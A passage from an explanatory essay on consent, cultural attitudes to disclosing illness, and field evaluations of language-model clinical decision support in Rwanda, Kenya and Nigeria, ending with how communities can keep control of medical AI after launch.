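### Why consent in an emergency is weak

Even if Pfizer's staff asked every parent and every parent said yes, that consent was weak. The parents had very sick children and little time, and the people asking for consent also controlled the treatment. A parent who believes the alternative is no treatment will agree to almost anything. Other treatment was available in Kano, but parents who hadn't heard about it had to decide as though it didn't exist.

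Researchers should still be able to run trials in emergencies, because a treatment for epidemic meningitis can only be tested on people who have it, and a pill that worked would have saved lives in later outbreaks. But these trials must rely more on other safeguards. A functioning ethics committee has to approve the plan beforehand, the comparison group needs a full dose of the standard treatment, and somebody independent should tell families where else they can go.

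For medical AI, the simplest remedy is to ask early. A clinic can explain the software when a family registers or brings a healthy baby for vaccination, and record the answer. If a convulsing child arrives and nobody has asked, staff can give the usual emergency care without waiting for consent. But that exception covers only established treatment, not an autonomous system that the team is still testing, so a clinician should make the decisions for that child. Staff can wait until she has recovered to ask about her data.

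### Who should hear about a fatal cancer

Consent depends on information, but people disagree about how much a patient should be told. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The researchers described a patient with an incurable cancer that had spread, and asked what the doctor should tell the patient and who should decide about life support.

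| Share who agreed | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that it will probably be fatal | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should decide about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

In every group, at least 90% thought the family should know, but respondents disagreed about whether the patient should know too. Most Korean Americans (57%) and 45% of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide about life support.

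Ethnicity predicted these views better than income, education or any other factor in the study, but it predicts an individual's view poorly. A clinic that hid the diagnosis from every elderly Korean American would go against the views of nearly half of them. The respondents were also judging an imaginary patient and may have wanted something different for themselves. They were all over 65 and lived in one part of California, so the percentages are weak evidence of what people in a district in Kenya or Peru would want.

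Attitudes also change. Among the Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers thought the patient should hear the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the others. American doctors changed even more. In 1961, 90% did not tell patients they had cancer, but by 1979, 97% made it their policy to tell them. Most American doctors rejected full disclosure within living memory, so it would be odd to treat it as a timeless Western value.

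Later work elsewhere also finds differences within families and between generations. In a South Korean survey that Young Ho Yun and colleagues published in 2004, 96% of cancer patients thought patients should be told if their illness is terminal, compared with 77% of relatives. *The role of social support among caregivers of people with cancer*, a study of Chinese and Arabic-speaking carers, reports that some relatives thought talking about cancer brought bad luck, although carers recognised it should not be taboo. One person interviewed for *The end-of-life needs of Aboriginal and immigrant communities* said Chinese people regard making a will as a curse, but the new generation was "much, much more open".

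### When talking about harm seems to cause it

Some patients believe that hearing bad news can harm them. Joseph Carrese, a doctor, and Lorna Rhodes interviewed 34 Navajo men and women in the American Southwest, eight of whom were health workers trained in Western medicine. As Health Progress' *Trends and Ideas* (1995) explains, they encountered the belief that thought and language shape reality, so people should think and speak positively. On this view, a surgeon who lists what could go wrong may help to bring it about, and a consent form meant to protect the patient would harm them.

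Carrese and Rhodes asked 22 of the participants about advance directives, documents in which people say what care they would want if they became too ill to speak. Only three found the idea even somewhat acceptable, and ten would not discuss it because they considered it too dangerous. The study is small, and Carrese and Rhodes said it represented a more traditional, though widely held, view. They wrote that some Navajo patients may expect frank discussion of risks.

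Others have quoted this result too broadly. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, says that 86% of those interviewed considered such planning a dangerous violation of Navajo values. That percentage matches the 19 of 22 people who did not find advance directives acceptable, not a share of all 34 participants. In the same paper, CMS warns that Native culture is not static.

Taboo may not be the main reason few Native Americans have advance directives. *Wakanki Ewastepikte* describes a project on a Northern Plains reservation in which two elders held 270 face-to-face sessions about advance directives. Nearly 93% of the people they met had never heard of a living will, and people wanted more information. These communities were not Navajo, so the result does not contradict Carrese and Rhodes, but an outsider could easily mistake this kind of lack of information for a cultural objection.

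Clinicians can also raise the subject more gently. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Ethics in the Balance* (2015) reports that Carrese later advised doctors to phrase information positively, involve healers and relatives, and prepare patients for news that might upset them. *Navajo Nation workers help elders prepare for journey to Creator* reports that Navajo health workers begin with a poem about dying in peace before discussing wills and resuscitation. Software could likewise say "this medicine works best if you take it with food" instead of listing what happens to people who don't.

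### Asking each patient

Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves or have their family do so. They argue that insisting on full disclosure against a patient's deepest values may be another form of "doctor knows best". Patients should be asked separately about being told and about deciding, because the Mexican Americans who used more English were more likely to want the patient told but no more likely to want the patient to decide.

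Timing matters because the question can give the answer away. A patient who is asked just after a scan how much she wants to know will guess that the news is bad. The software should therefore ask everyone at registration. It might say:

> "Some people like to hear everything about their health. Some like a relative to hear it first. Others just want to know what to do. What would you like?"

Suppose an older woman answers that her eldest son should hear first. The software asks whether he should also make decisions or only pass on the news, and whether there is anybody who should not know. She says that he may decide about hospital but that her brother-in-law must hear nothing. The software then checks that it has understood:

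> "I will speak to your son first, and he can decide about hospital. I will not tell your brother-in-law. You can change this at any time, and you can always ask me yourself."

The last sentence of the script matters most, because people can feel differently once they are ill. The software should repeat the question at later visits and before any major treatment. The script avoids even the phrase "bad news" because some patients fear that words can cause harm. Local people should help write and test the wording.

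### A husband who answers for his wife

Suppose a husband holds the phone and answers every question for his wife. She may have asked him to, or she may have no safe way to object. The software can't determine which is true from typed answers. A voice check could show who spoke, but not whether she was free to disagree.

Staff can routinely see every patient alone at each visit, for example while a nurse weighs her, so that her husband has no reason to think anybody suspects him. The patient can then hear questions through headphones or answer by touching pictures. If she wants her husband to decide, the clinic records that as her choice and asks again later. If she doesn't, the software should not send a message about her decision to a phone that he reads. Until somebody has spoken to her alone, the project should not count his answers as her consent, although urgent care shouldn't wait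 for that conversation.

Consent is harder to settle when the patient is a child, because both parents have a claim. Jegede describes an 18-month-old boy in Kano who had lost the use of a leg, probably because of polio. His mother said he had never had the vaccine because her husband did not allow it. Software that accepts the first parent's answer would favour whichever parent has the phone. When parents disagree, the software should pass the case to a health worker, who can talk to both of them and knows what the law allows.

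### A family that wants to hide a diagnosis

A daughter asks the software not to tell her father that he has cancer. If he has already said that she should hear such news first, the software can do as she asks. If nobody has asked him what he wants, her request is not enough, because relatives often want patients to be told less than the patients themselves want to know. Someone should ask him how much he wants to know, without revealing the result.

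The software should not lie to him in either case. If he asks directly whether he has cancer, it can say that it has his results, that he wanted his daughter to hear them first, and that he can change his mind now. This reveals that there is something to discuss, but he has probably guessed that already. Blackhall and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely deceive a seriously ill patient who keeps getting worse. The daughter should know this rule from the start, so that she doesn't expect the software to lie to him.

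Some facts can't be told only to the family. A man with tuberculosis has to know enough to protect the people he lives with, and a patient can't validly agree to major surgery without knowing roughly what it is for. A clinician should have these conversations with the patient. A language model that has in its records a diagnosis the patient hasn't been told may also reveal it in an answer about diet or painkillers. It is safer to keep the diagnosis out of the part of the system that talks to the patient, and to let a clinician disclose it if the patient asks.

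### Ubuntu and the limits of group consent

Asking each patient still puts the individual at the centre, and critics who draw on ubuntu object to that. *Questioning Our Principles* makes a similar argument from anthropology, calling individual autonomy a Euro-American value that does not suit every setting. Mahamadou and colleagues explain that if people become who they are through others, then relatives have a stake in a patient's health, and many Africans would expect them to know about an illness and help decide how to treat it.

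Authorities in Kano have both accepted and refused medical projects on other people's behalf, which makes its history a good test of group consent. By Pfizer's account, the government approved the Trovan trial in 1996, but that did not help the parents who say nobody asked them. In January 2004 the Kano government defended its vaccine boycott as the lesser of two evils, arguing that it was better to sacrifice "two, three, four, five even ten children to polio" than to risk making huge numbers of girls infertile. Jegede thinks the leaders believed they were protecting their people. But the vaccine did not endanger girls' fertility, and parents who wanted it had no part in the decision.

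Mahamadou and colleagues acknowledge that a communal approach becomes difficult when an individual's interests compete with a gatekeeper's, and that not everyone in Africa accepts ubuntu. They suggest in one passage that community consent may be enough for research in some settings, but in another they describe it as extra protection on top of individual consent. They state clearly that every patient should be able to decline clinical AI.

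The criticism is right about how people make decisions, and a clinic can act on it by inviting relatives into the conversation, giving the household a night to talk, and accepting an answer that the family reached together. The clinic can do all this and still ask the patient the question in private. Asking takes only a minute, and if her family doesn't speak for her, it may be her only chance to say so.

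### What patients should know about the software

Patients may choose to hear little about their illness, but they need to know that software is making the decision, because otherwise they can't refuse it. Mahamadou and colleagues argue that health workers everywhere should talk to patients about the use of AI in their care. The word "AI" may mean nothing to a patient, and one who hears a friendly voice in her own language may assume that it belongs to a nurse. A short explanation should cover:

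- what the software may do without anyone's approval, such as sending a child to hospital
- how often it has been wrong with patients like her, or the fact that nobody has checked
- who can overrule it, how to reach that person and who is responsible if it causes harm
- what happens to her information.

The reasons behind the software's advice are harder to explain, because nobody can fully trace how some systems reach a recommendation. Mahamadou and colleagues ask whether doctors should offer treatments they do not understand. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they work. A patient can reasonably accept software only if there is comparable evidence that it works.

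The rules on disclosure are uneven. The WHO's 2021 guidance on AI for health, which is not binding, calls for valid informed consent and says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. Such control is hard to reconcile with software that acts without anyone approving the case. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious. A California law in force since 2025 requires clinics to label messages that generative AI has written about a patient's health, and to say how to reach a human. It exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

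Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 goes beyond requiring notice by giving people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that significantly affect them. Anyone who receives such a decision must also get written notice of it and can ask for a new decision, though written notice is of little use to a patient who can't read. One exception to this right is consent, so a patient who hurriedly gives a thumbprint at the clinic door could give up the right to have a person decide.

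## Testing whether the system helps these patients

Patients are entitled to know how often the software has been wrong with people like them, and only tests with local patients can measure that. It makes sense to start with the tests that expose the fewest people to the software's mistakes, and to expose more people only after it has done well.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
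|---|---|---|---|
| Local questions | The model answers questions from local health workers, and clinicians score the answers | Whether it knows the local diseases, medicines and language | How it copes with incomplete notes, or whether anyone acts on the answers |
| Silent running | The model reads real cases as they arrive, but its output doesn't reach the people giving or receiving care | How accurate its risk estimates are here, and how many patients it would refer | How staff and families respond to it |
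| Supervised use | Staff see the advice, or approve each action before it happens | Whether they follow it, how much time it takes and how often it is unsafe | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or clinicians get the software | Whether it makes patients better or worse off | Rare harms, unless the trial is huge, and effects in very different places |

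Silent running is especially useful for software that refers children to hospital, because the team can check its risk estimates before any family acts on them. A clinician outside the consultation should still read the output the same day, because no test justifies ignoring signs of a dangerous illness. Testing on live cases can also reveal problems that stored cases don't, such as the unreadable photographs in Thailand.

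Teams often measure agreement with local staff because it is quick. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports that an AI-assisted system for tracking fevers in four Ugandan districts mostly agreed with Village Health Teams, the country's community health workers. That is a reasonable early check, but like the agreement rates in Utah, it can't reveal mistakes that the system and the staff share. Finding those requires laboratory tests or a later visit to the patient.

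### Rwanda: 5,609 questions from community health workers

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that used questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. The workers recorded themselves in Kinyarwanda, the national language, describing typical patients and asking what to do. They submitted 7,143 questions. Nurses rejected 1,534 under rules that excluded inaudible recordings and cases with too little information, which left 5,609.

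Fourteen Rwandan general practitioners, six senior nurses and five language models answered questions. Six senior doctors then scored the answers in a random sample of 524 question-answer pairs from 1 to 5 on eleven points, such as agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and understanding of local context. The researchers dropped 18 pairs on which the doctors could not resolve their disagreements and analysed the other 506.

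In English, Google's Gemini-2 Flash averaged 4.56, OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53 and its o3-mini 4.49. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.16 and Meditron-70B, a medical model, 3.99. All five scored higher than the local clinicians, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points.

Some of the models' lead probably reflects style. Rutunda and colleagues note that the doctors seemed to favour the models' long, structured answers over the clinicians' short ones. The general practitioners' answers scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. A health worker attending to a sick child might prefer the shorter answer, but no health workers scored the answers.

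Apart from Meditron, whose output was unusable, the models scored only 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda. The drop could be larger in practice. Nurses and linguists corrected the speech-recognition transcripts before any model received them, but a health worker using a phone would have no linguist to correct them. The nurses had also removed the vaguest questions, which are the most likely to mislead a model.

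A model's answer cost about a third of a US cent in English and 0.44 cents in Kinyarwanda, compared with $3.80 for a nurse's and $5.43 for a general practitioner's. Checking the answers is expensive, though, because each doctor who scored them earned $9.17 per question-answer pair. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, the answers would cost about $66,000 a year, but checking them all would cost more than $13 million, even at a tenth of the doctors' rate. A health ministry could afford to check only a sample, so it would need to decide which kinds of cases to check most often.

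### Kenya: fewer errors in the records

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often works without a doctor. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the patient's record as the clinical officer types. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the officer may ignore, and red for a serious concern that the officer has to read before continuing.

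*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda tested an earlier version by auditing 100 random cases. Its staff found no harmful advice in the 99 cases they could assess, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. This follows from a rule of thumb that when nothing goes wrong in n cases, the true rate could be as high as 3/n. At more than 1,000 visits a day, a 3% rate would mean about 30 harmful pieces of advice daily.

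Penda then gave a new version of the software to half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the software. The software prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the software said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. The study's figures also imply that physician reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. Since only about 4% of patients said they weren't better, most of these errors can't be making much difference in the short term.

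Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. They also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the visits. Its ratings showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did, with 22% fewer treatment errors instead of 13%. Teams that use one language model to grade another should check some of the grades against clinicians' grades.

### Kenya: the randomised trial

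In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the same tool in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned each patient after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group the patient was in.

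The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. A case counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or died, or if there was an error such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases met these criteria.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit, though a very large one is unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

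None of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, appeared to result from the software. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. It also took place in private city clinics that already audited their care, and it excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or could not be reached for follow-up, so it would not have included a family in a remote village with no phone.

### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

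The raw percentages are slightly worse with AI, but the adjusted figure is better. This can happen when clinics differ both in how often treatment fails and in what share of their patients have a clinician with AI. In these invented figures, one clinic sees sicker people, and most of its patients are in the AI group.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
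| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

Treatment fails less often with AI at each clinic but more often overall, because two-thirds of the AI patients come from the clinic where failure is more common. Comparing patients only within the same clinic gives an odds ratio for failure of about 0.75 with AI.

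The Kenyan groups were uneven in this way. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while Pipeline had 90 with and 585 without. The planned analysis therefore adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, and the estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. The uneven split across clinics is the most likely explanation for the reversal, but the adjusted figure depends on a statistical model and on fewer than 200 failures. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure does not show that the raw count was higher with AI.

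A future trial could largely avoid the problem by randomly assigning the software to about half of the clinicians in each clinic.

### Why a firm answer might need 139,000 patients

The trial's planners expected treatment to fail for 2% of patients without AI and enrolled enough people to detect a fall to 1%. Few medical tools halve failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 0.05 level, each group needs roughly

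7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The difference is squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

| Share with a bad outcome, without and with AI | Patients needed in both groups together |
|---|---|
| 2.0% and 1.0% | About 4,600 |
| 2.0% and 1.5% | About 21,600 |
| 0.4% and 0.3% | About 109,500 |

These are minimums. The Kenyan researchers multiplied their own figure by 1.5, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and added more to allow for dropouts.

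Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial and chief AI officer at PATH, which sponsored it, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people because treatment failures are rare. The paper gives a figure of more than 100,000 for hospital admissions and deaths, which were even rarer, at 0.3% with AI and 0.4% without. The last row of the table shows why so many people are needed.

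A trial of that size would be very expensive as a separate project, but a national programme could build one into its launch. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) lists Horizon 1000 among the Gates Foundation's projects in the country. The programme aims to reach 1,000 clinics across several countries. If it chose at random which clinics start first, 139 patients from each would make 139,000. The trial would probably need more than that, since patients at the same clinic resemble one another, but the clinics will be treating those patients anyway.

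### What 1,000 red alerts showed

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 (4.2%).

Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their decision was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Even if that includes all 195 cases of full compliance, the panel found at least 521 of the 805 departures from the advice unjustified. Ignored advice is one plausible reason the software did not clearly help patients.

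The review is weak evidence that the software should act alone. Without a clinical officer, the software would also have carried out its 42 unsafe or inappropriate pieces of advice. The panel also judged from written records, and the published results don't include the officers' reasons for departing from the advice. An officer may have known that the patient couldn't afford the test or had already refused it.

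The officers made every decision, so the trial did not test autonomy. An independent board monitored safety and reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients, but the researchers set no formal rules for stopping early if the software proved effective, because it only gave advice. A trial of autonomous software should set in advance how much harm would end the trial. The team can't count on a regulator to require this, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

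### Nigeria: doctors who examined the same patients

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a stricter standard at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The study covered 660 patient visits and went as follows:

1. A community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma, examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it.
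3. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment, so nobody's care depended on the software.
4. The researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients whose age, sex and symptoms made a test worthwhile.
5. The doctor rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

In the early weeks, an error in the record system always showed doctors the original plan first. The researchers discarded the ratings from those weeks and kept 491 visits for this part of the study.

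The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and said after 95% of visits that the software had helped them provide better care. The doctors found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often, but they included more useless tests.

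The laboratory results were also mixed. The software led workers to drop 30 planned malaria tests that would have been negative, which would save money in ordinary care. It also led them to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, but only one of each was positive. Most people with anaemia or a urinary infection still went untested.

The software suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed were improvements by this standard. The workers were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the good advice, which casts doubt on whether a health worker will catch the software's mistakes.

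In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they say more mildly that current models seem able to improve some aspects of care modestly. The milder conclusion fits the evidence better, because the study covered two clinics and measured plans that nobody carried out, and a tool this cheap might be worth having for a small benefit. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) add in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* that malaria was out of season and that these workers were better trained than most.

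### Why a review of records can look better than the patients' results

| Study | Model | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutunda and colleagues, Rwanda | Gemini-2 Flash, GPT-4o and three others | Senior doctors reading written answers | All five models beat local clinicians |
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | GPT-4o | Physicians reading visit records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors |
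| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | GPT-4o, May 2025 release | What happened to patients within 14 days | No significant difference |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | o1-mini | Doctors who examined the same patients, and laboratory tests | No significant improvement on average |

The results look better when the judges see only text. The Nigerian study tested this by having three academic physicians review the records of 59 patients. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. The doctors who had examined those same 59 patients saw a drop of only 4 points, which could have been chance. The researchers picked patients whose plans were especially poor or had changed a lot, so the figures don't describe the clinics as a whole, but they allow a fair comparison of the two sets of judges.

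The gap exists partly because a reviewer can check a record only against itself. If a health worker never asks about a cough, the record can look complete and consistent but still be wrong. Language models are also good at writing tidy notes. In the Kenyan trial, when clinicians had AI, the panel was considerably more likely to rate their notes as comprehensive and their treatment plans as appropriate, but patients did not clearly do better.

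Measuring outcomes can also miss real benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that led to a diagnosis of congenital heart disease. If she had sent him home and the cold had cleared up, a 14-day trial would have counted his visit as a success. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that outcomes such as death matter most to patients but are hard to attribute to the software, while measures that are easy to attribute matter less.

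In Nigeria, the two sets of judges seem to have disagreed mainly about high blood pressure. The academics gave the software much more credit for getting it treated. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the clinic doctors may have thought that the patient had come about something else and wouldn't keep taking the tablets. The clinics' instructions to the model described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart trouble. In the paper's example, the model nevertheless recommended urgent attention for a blood pressure of 163/107 in a patient with a painful leg.

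Whether to start years of treatment for a painless condition is partly a question of values. Many doctors would say the model was right, but the study did not collect the patients' views.

### Stronger models and newer trials

Companies have since released much stronger models than any of these. It can also be hard to tell which model a study tested. For the Nigerian study, the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025) gives a specific version of o1-mini, while *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) refers to "GPT4". The registry entry is more likely to be correct because it is more precise. A project should record the exact version it tests, and repeat at least the local questions and silent running whenever the supplier changes the model.

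A stronger model will probably know more medicine, but some of the problems had other causes. Abaluck and colleagues reran their model with the doctor's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's. A better model might interpret the same notes better, but it can't recover a symptom that nobody recorded, make a clinician follow its advice or pay a family's bus fare.

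Newer studies have not yet settled whether patients benefit:

- *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* randomised 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. Those with access to GPT-4o performed better, but on written cases.
- Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, gave a small open model extra training on more than 36,000 Nigerian questions and answers about maternal health. Its scores rose by 4.9% overall. The researchers work for HelpMum, the organisation that makes the tool.
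- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested whether a purpose-built assistant prepares patients for an appointment better than an ordinary chatbot. It ran in the United States through a Google app, so it says little about villages where several people share one phone.

### Measuring whether the system does what patients want

The studies in Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria measured knowledge, errors and health. None of them tested whether the software pursued what patients said they wanted. The Kenyan trial came closest, with a satisfaction survey of 826 patients. The median score was 4 with and without AI, and 95% of patients thought the length of the consultation was "just right". But patients never saw the software's screen, so their answers are about the clinical officer. In Rwanda, senior doctors rather than patients judged whether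 answers suited the local context.

A team can add its own measures with little extra work, especially if it already phones patients after a visit, as the Kenyan researchers did.

| Measure | How to collect it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Ask each patient in private, and record the answer and any reason | Groups that distrust the software |
| Advice not followed | Ask staff and families whether the advice was wrong, impossible or unwelcome | Whether to correct the system's facts, constraints or values |
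| The patient's own aim | Ask on arrival what the patient most wants from the visit, and on the phone whether it happened | Software that deals with what doctors care about and overlooks why the patient came |
| Second thoughts | Ask families a week later whether they would make the same choice again, knowing what they knew then | A referral threshold that is too high or too low |

Each of these measures can mislead. In Kenya, 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined to take part, but they were refusing a research study, so this doesn't measure how many people object to AI. A family whose child recovered at home will tend to approve of having stayed there. Patients may also be pleased with software that gives them antibiotics for a cold. The team should therefore report these measures alongside health results, never instead of them.

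A trial can also judge the software by the villagers' own trade-offs. In the invented example of the two villages, people in the village with a road counted one missed serious case as equal to 20 needless trips, while people in the village without one counted it as equal to 8. Suppose a trial compares the software with a nurse working alone and finds the following for every 1,000 feverish children.

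| | Serious cases missed | Needless trips | Total loss, village with a road | Total loss, village without a road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 5 | 40 | 5 × 20 + 40 = 140 | 5 × 8 + 40 = 80 |
| Software | 2 | 80 | 2 × 20 + 80 = 120 | 2 × 8 + 80 = 96 |

The village with a road is better off with the software, and the village without one is better off with the nurse, judging each by its own people's standard. Someone who compared only the number of missed cases would recommend the software to both. The village without a road might still want the software with a higher referral threshold, and the team could then test that version.

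Researchers should also break down every result by language, sex and distance from the hospital. The Kenyan trial found no sign that the software's effect varied with patients' age or sex, but there were so few failures that the trial could have missed a substantial difference. The published results do not compare languages or distances.

Fit with values is easier to compare between groups because the events are more common. Suppose 90% of Kinyarwanda speakers and 80% of people who speak another language follow the software's advice. By the same formula, about 200 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect that gap. The team would then have to ask the second group why, since the translation may be poor or they may understand the advice and not want it.

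## Keeping control in the community after launch

A trial tests one version of the software, from one supplier, for the use the community agreed to. After launch, the supplier can update the model, be sold or go bankrupt, and someone can find a new use for the patients' records. Within months, the community may have a different system from the one it approved, without having agreed to any of the changes.

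### When permission runs out

The team can start by writing down what the permission covers: the version of the model, the actions it may take, the patients it treats, the uses of their data and the company responsible. The agreement also has to specify which changes need a fresh request, and who can stop the software in the meantime. Asking about every change would not work, because suppliers fix small faults all the time and people invited to a meeting every week will stop coming. The panel in this table is a small group of residents who oversee the system.

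| What changes | When the team must ask again | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The new version decides more than an agreed share of local test cases differently, or misses a danger sign that the old one caught | A clinician, for a patient or a clinic; the panel, for its own area; the ministry, everywhere |
| The software's role | It starts to act without approval, treats a new illness or age group, or loses a person who used to check it | The panel or the ministry |
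| The data | Somebody wants to use the records for a new purpose or send them to a new organisation | The panel, for the whole community's records; each patient, for her own |
| The supplier | The company is sold, moves the data abroad or runs short of money | The ministry, which must also keep care going |

Regulators take a similar approach. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer list planned changes to an AI device and how it will test them, then make those changes without applying again. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", unless the company described the change at the start. These rules are mainly about safety and performance, so an update that causes the system to refer fewer children might satisfy a regulator and still break an agreement with a village.

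A change in an AI tool's role is easy to overlook because the software may stay the same. In Ethiopia, the charity Last Mile Health and the health ministry run HEP Assist, a call centre where clinical supervisors use an AI tool to advise community health workers by phone. By March 2026 it had handled more than 6,700 consultations. They now plan to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 health workers. That would be faster, but it would remove the supervisor who reads the advice first, so people who accepted the call centre have not yet accepted the new arrangement.

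Stopping the software can also harm patients if it catches illnesses that staff miss. One solution is to make short halts easier than long ones. For example, the panel could suspend the software for 14 days on its own authority, then review the evidence with an independent clinician. Staff should also practise working without the software in case it is halted suddenly, as Target Malaria was in Burkina Faso.

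### Illustrative example: comparing two versions

In the invented village with a road, the software refers a child whose risk of serious illness is above 4.8%. Suppose an update changes how the software estimates risk. A child whom the old version put at 6% now comes out at 4% and stays at home, even though the rule the village agreed to hasn't changed.

The team can detect this by running both versions on the same 500 stored cases.

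| | New version refers | New version keeps at home |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refers | 50 | 10 |
| Old version keeps at home | 25 | 415 |

The old version refers 60 children and the new one refers 75. The decision changed for 35 children (7%), of whom 25 are newly referred and ten who would have gone to hospital now stay at home. The totals show only the net increase of 15, which could make the update seem simply more cautious. A clinician should read the ten cases that are no longer referred first.

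Language models can give different answers to the same case, so the team should also run the old version twice. If its answers differ between runs in 4% of cases, a 7% difference between versions is weaker evidence that the update changed the model's answers. The contract should forbid updates without notice, and the team can repeat a few of the cases every week to check for unannounced ones. If the new version is more accurate, the panel has a good reason to accept it quickly.

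### Blood given for diabetes research

The best-known dispute about a new use for old data concerns the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) gives the history, mostly from an investigator's report. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an Arizona State University anthropologist who had worked with the tribe since 1963, to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, but she almost immediately applied for a grant to study schizophrenia among them, and received it.

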